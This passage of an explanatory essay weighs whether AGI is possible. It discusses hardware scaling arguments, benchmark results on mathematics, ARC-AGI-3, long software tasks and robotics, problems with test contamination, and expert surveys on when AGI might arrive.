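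Demand for laundry robots doesn't affect whether a machine could fold laundry. The cost of collecting examples is a better argument, but it concerns practical feasibility. Some definitions of AGI, such as the one by Morris and colleagues, leave out physical tasks, so a machine could meet them without being able to fold laundry.

### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, a computer scientist who works on making AI programs run faster, wrote a reply the same month. His employer, Together AI, summarised his main point in *Research POV* (2025): leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and models answering users often use less than 10 per cent. Fu also argued that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 of the newest chips could do.

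If Fu is right about training, better software could make it up to five times as fast on the same chips. Companies could make that gain only once, and it would equal about one year's growth in training runs at the recent rate. Some of the idle capacity also comes from the problem Dettmers describes, because a chip can't do arithmetic until the data it needs arrives from memory. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026), a podcast with both men, Dettmers again stressed how moving data slows chips, and Fu stressed the performance that better software could recover. Their claims are compatible, and they disagree mainly about how much improvement is still possible.

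Some evidence suggests that people are getting better at using the hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Better chips, better algorithms and competition between companies all contributed to the drop.

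### Whether GPUs peaked in 2018

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* provides a check on the claim about 2018. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not by itself raise a chip's score. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Nearly all the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell.

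Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. Some of that gain may have come before 2018, so the A100, launched in 2020, is a fairer comparison. The GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as an A100 did in late 2023. This counts against a peak in 2018, even allowing for Dettmers's point about precision. He could still object that Epoch AI used the manufacturers' peak figures, which don't show whether memory can supply data fast enough to reach that performance.

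### The forecast after one year

Scaling didn't stop in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in its November update that the computation used to train leading language models had grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. Its index of AI ability had also kept rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dettmers had suggested in the essay that Google's Gemini model might signal a plateau, but the 2026 figures don't show one. However, he allowed for up to two more years of scaling, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before the end of 2027.

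The same figures fit his more general claim quite well, since steady gains on the index have taken exponentially growing computation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the units of such an index are partly a matter of choice. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a leading training run grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, if a leading run costs $1 billion in 2026, one in 2031 would cost more than $500 billion. Growth has to slow eventually, though Epoch AI expects the trends to last until 2030.

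*Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* quotes an older piece in which Dettmers expected computers to reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years" and remain far short of the brain. Predicting when a technology will stop improving is difficult, so his dates deserve less confidence than his account of why memory is expensive.

### If chips stopped improving

Even if Dettmers is right and no chip is ever much better than today's, it wouldn't follow that AGI is impossible. Given enough memory and time, today's chips can run any program that a better chip could, and people can buy more of them, so the limit would be on speed and cost.

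The hardware might not cost much. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is about the peak speed of a single H100, which cost around $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The high estimate of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would take a hundred H100s, or $2.6 million. If the chips ran at a fifth of their peak speed, both costs would be five times higher. A detailed simulation of the brain could cost much more, because its memory alone might require thousands of chips. On most estimates, though, people already have enough hardware for a machine that matches one person but still need the right program.

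An end to hardware progress would matter much more for finding that program. AI companies have made progress largely by training bigger models, and if that became too expensive, they would have to rely on better ideas. Dettmers doubts these would help much because he considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to the best that physics allows. He gives reasons why it moves information efficiently but doesn't prove that another design couldn't learn more from the same computation, and the brain learns to speak from far less text than these models need.

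Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to support a baby with a bigger brain. Even if this is true, the limit comes from mammalian pregnancy and doesn't apply to computers. A data centre can use tens of millions of times as much power as a brain.

A silicon chip may not be able to do the brain's work on the brain's 20 watts. A synapse stores its strength in the same place where it acts on a signal, so the brain avoids most of the traffic between memory and processor, and its parts work slowly, which saves energy. Engineers have built experimental chips that copy some of these features, but none yet performs anything like the full range of human tasks. If silicon needed a megawatt to match a brain, the machine would be expensive to run, but its electricity would cost only about $100 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

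## What AI systems can and cannot do now

Existing hardware may already be enough for a machine to match one person, so a lot depends on the quality of the software. The most useful evidence comes from tests given to both people and machines, though the hardest tasks often have no human score. New models appear every few weeks, so a score is hard to interpret without its date.

### Mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0 per cent and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 97.6 per cent. The later scores are for a corrected set of 43 problems, because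 Epoch AI had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In 2025, Epoch AI also gave a sample of easier FrontierMath problems to eight teams of experts and strong undergraduates, and the average team solved 19 per cent in four and a half hours.

All those problems had known answers. Open problems are a better test of discovery, because there is no published solution for a system to memorise. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains a website about Erdős problems, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

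Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. Nobody had solved any of them when the test began, though some had probably received little attention. Epoch AI has since recorded solutions to 17 of the problems, and some of those solutions may have been found without AI.

The score of 3 per cent contrasts with OpenAI's claim, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. The difference is due partly to budget and partly to selection. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI also failed on other major problems and hasn't disclosed how many. Ten successes in 20 attempts would be far more impressive than ten in 1,000. Some problems may also have stayed open because nobody had tried using a model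 to solve them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that two older models proved one of the ten results once people gave them the problem.

All ten results came with Lean proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in August that none had been peer reviewed. There was reason for caution because in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president had claimed that GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had in fact found solutions already in the literature.

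### What mathematicians have verified

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the results are at different stages of verification and that roughly 42 per cent of the main ones have Lean versions. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 groups of manuscripts and counts 19 labelled as having a formal version of the headline result, but notes that many of these labels are unchecked.

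Even a proof that Lean accepts may not establish what the paper claims. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection, a manuscript about two-dimensional simplicial complexes, which are shapes built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out the words "two-dimensional", as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation, so Lean has checked a different statement. A group of critics has raised a similar objection to OpenAI's most famous claim, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The group argues that parts of the proof don't match their Lean versions, but doesn't say whether the proof itself is wrong.

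People make this kind of mistake too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 published theorems whose statements people translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. By 2 October 2026, an AI system had produced complete Lean proofs of 40 of the theorems, though it could follow the published proofs.

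*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system called OSVerify found a non-trivial mistake in every one of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed the mistakes, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held. In another case, leading models found nothing wrong with a draft in twelve rounds of checks, but OSVerify then found an error in it. The mathematics is therefore much better than a sceptic in 2024 would have predicted, but someone other than the model that wrote it still needs to check it carefully.

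### Learning unfamiliar rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how efficiently a player learns a new game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, designed the games to need no language or specialist knowledge, and keeps most of them secret.

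The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a* actions, the machine gets (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> for that level, with only a small bonus possible for beating the person. A machine that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the secret ones. People find other unfamiliar games hard as well. In *Game2Player*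 (2026), 15 first-time players succeeded at 51.8 per cent of the tasks in a different set of games.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports Astra's scores on secret games. These scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the model each position and sends back its move.

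| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes it chooses to write | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when it gets long |
| Score at maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Score at high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness doesn't keep Astra's reasoning between moves, so Astra has to reconstruct it from its notes. Human players don't have this handicap, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which news reports often compare, come from different harnesses. OpenAI found in July that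 keeping and condensing Sol's reasoning raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it represents a better-than-average player. However, the Astra run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

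### Long tasks at a computer

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can get before a model usually fails. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people need. The *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

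By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results or lies beyond the longest task in the set. Longer tasks would fix this, but paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

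A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because a program must be able to score them. Such a horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace a programmer for two working days.

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can use ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's simulations, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks in the original OSWorld of 2024, but the new version has different tasks, so the similar figures don't show that Astra has reached human level.

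Results on professional work are similar. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports a score of 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of multi-step jobs. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 5.2 points higher, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. On a test about real spreadsheets and reports, the new model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. That consistency would matter to an employer, because it is hard to rely on an analyst who sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes gets it wrong.

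### Learning from few examples and on the job

A machine can learn some things from as little experience as a person needs. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues showed people and a program a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another example of it among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time and the program 3.3 per cent. However, the program had a built-in theory of how people draw with a pen, and it worked only with handwritten characters.

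Video games allow a similar comparison. Google DeepMind's 2015 Atari program practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the professional tester it competed with had about two hours. By 2021, a program called EfficientZero beat the usual human scores on more than half of 26 Atari games after two hours of play. ARC-AGI-3 extends this result to games the model has never seen, though Astra had already been trained on far more text than any person has read.

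There is much less evidence about learning on the job. In 2025 METR compared outside contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code, and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. Familiarity with a project therefore makes a large difference, and time horizons mostly compare models with skilled people who lack it. A model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, so it has to keep what it learns about an employer in notes or a condensed record of earlier work. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this can work very well over one game. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave a model and a new employee the same job for six months and compared their progress.

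### Research and physical work

Research is a hard case because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models have since had successors. But the result suggests that a model can do nearly every step of a research project and still fail overall, perhaps because it can't tell which findings matter.

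Robots do best where the job hardly varies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. Failing once in every 25 attempts would be a lot for a human worker doing the same simple job. Housework is harder for robots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which gave simulated robots 50 household chores, the winning entry earned only about a quarter of the available credit. That result is a year old and robots have probably improved, but there is no sign of one that could work in an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a human cook.

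### Whether the tests can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith distrust scores like these, partly because answers leak into training data. They also complain that the tests contain mistakes and that companies tune their models to the tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and runs the projects' own tests on its repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that a strong model often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of those 138. Some of the tests rejected correct repairs. The company also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

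Leaked answers raise a model's score, while faulty tests lower it. If all 82 or so flawed problems rejected good repairs, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score about 84 per cent, so a much higher score would suggest that a model had seen them. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, when it was released, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the drop.

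Test material can leak into a model's training data in ways that are hard to spot. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, correctly matched numbers to colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. It had evidently trained on a lot of material from those tests.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users choose between two anonymous answers. A study cited by Landgrebe and Smith found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. Votes also measure what people like, so they can rank models differently from tests. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the Arena ranking for 23–29 November, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, yet PYMNTS reports that Fable had overtaken the same Gemini model on an index of test scores.

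All this is a good reason to ignore small differences between models and to distrust old public tests, but it can't explain results on problems whose answers didn't exist when the model was trained. As of 29 October 2026, no model Epoch AI had tested had a knowledge cutoff later than June, and every recorded solution to the 68 Erdős problems came after June. So Astra can't have memorised its two solutions, although it may well have combined methods from its training data. Most of the ARC-AGI-3 games are secret. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, but Astra would still have had to learn each new game's rules by playing.

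OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes SRE-Bench, a security test in which models must work out how software functions without seeing its source code. Astra completed 88.0 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 55.9 per cent. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they are hard to attribute to memory because the software was new and its source code was kept secret.

Astra's score on the secret ARC-AGI-3 games counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on new kinds of problem. They could answer that their argument is about open worlds, while the games are tiny closed ones in which the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize also says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens their prediction, which would then cover only some kinds of new problem. Landgrebe and Smith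 also concede that faulty tests don't show that AGI is impossible.

### From some tasks to all tasks

One success refutes the claim that no machine could do a particular task. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's results on problems such as the unit distance problem "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, so computers can do at least some original mathematics.

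No number of successes can show that a machine could do *every* task. Suppose a machine matched people on 300 tasks drawn at random from everything people do. A statistician could then say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at fewer than 1 per cent of tasks, because a machine that failed at 1 per cent would pass all 300 only about one time in 20 (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). That could still leave a great deal of work it cannot do. Real tests give even less assurance, because nobody has a list of all human tasks to draw from, and designers prefer tasks that are quick to run and easy to score, so they rarely include tasks such as comforting a bereaved child or running a small charity for ten years.

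People looking at the same scores disagree about AGI partly because they define it differently. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). ARC Prize, whose test Astra had just beaten, said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. OpenAI's definition covers most economically valuable work, while ARC Prize's requires the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A near-perfect score on one set of games doesn't show whether Astra meets either definition.

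Failures are just as easy to misread, because a failed test shows only what one system did at one time, with one budget and harness. For example, before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected that even a model that solved a game would still need far more actions to explore it than a person would. ARC Prize reported that, six months after the launch, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline.

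Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that current models can't invent a new *kind* of mathematical object. One of his examples is Évariste Galois. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved that way, but nobody knew how to tell which. Galois answered the question by studying the ways an equation's solutions can be rearranged, and this work helped to create group theory. Gangloff argues that no search through existing kinds of object, however long, would have found this answer.

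He thinks that today's models work by recombining existing ideas, and that if so, they can't make such inventions even in principle. But he says he infers this from the results so far and can't prove it. His argument covers only current models, so another kind of machine might succeed where they fail. The barrier will also be hard to test. Galois's main work wasn't published until 1846, 14 years after his death, and a machine's first new concept might also go unrecognised for years. Most professional mathematicians never invent anything comparable, so a machine could match nearly all of them without doing so either.

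### What experts expect

None of the three best-known recent surveys of experts included a question about whether a law of physics or a theorem rules out AGI, though such surveys are often quoted as evidence about whether AGI is possible.

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers whose work had appeared in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption. Assuming that science continued without major disruption, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When the survey asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should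 be much closer. The 69-year gap suggests that the respondents didn't have firm views and that the wording strongly affected their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, before Astra's release. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. A separate group of forecasters with strong records gave 2047. The other 20 per cent covers wars, bans, lack of money and arguments about the definition, as well as the possibility that AGI is impossible. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates the pace of progress.

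The third survey was about present methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered a question about scaling up current approaches, 76 per cent thought this was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can hold this view and still expect AGI within 20 years by another route. It's also unclear whether the 76 per cent would see newer systems as scaled-up versions of those approaches or as something new. Astra is a large neural network like the models of early 2025, but companies have since changed how they train such networks and how they let them reason.
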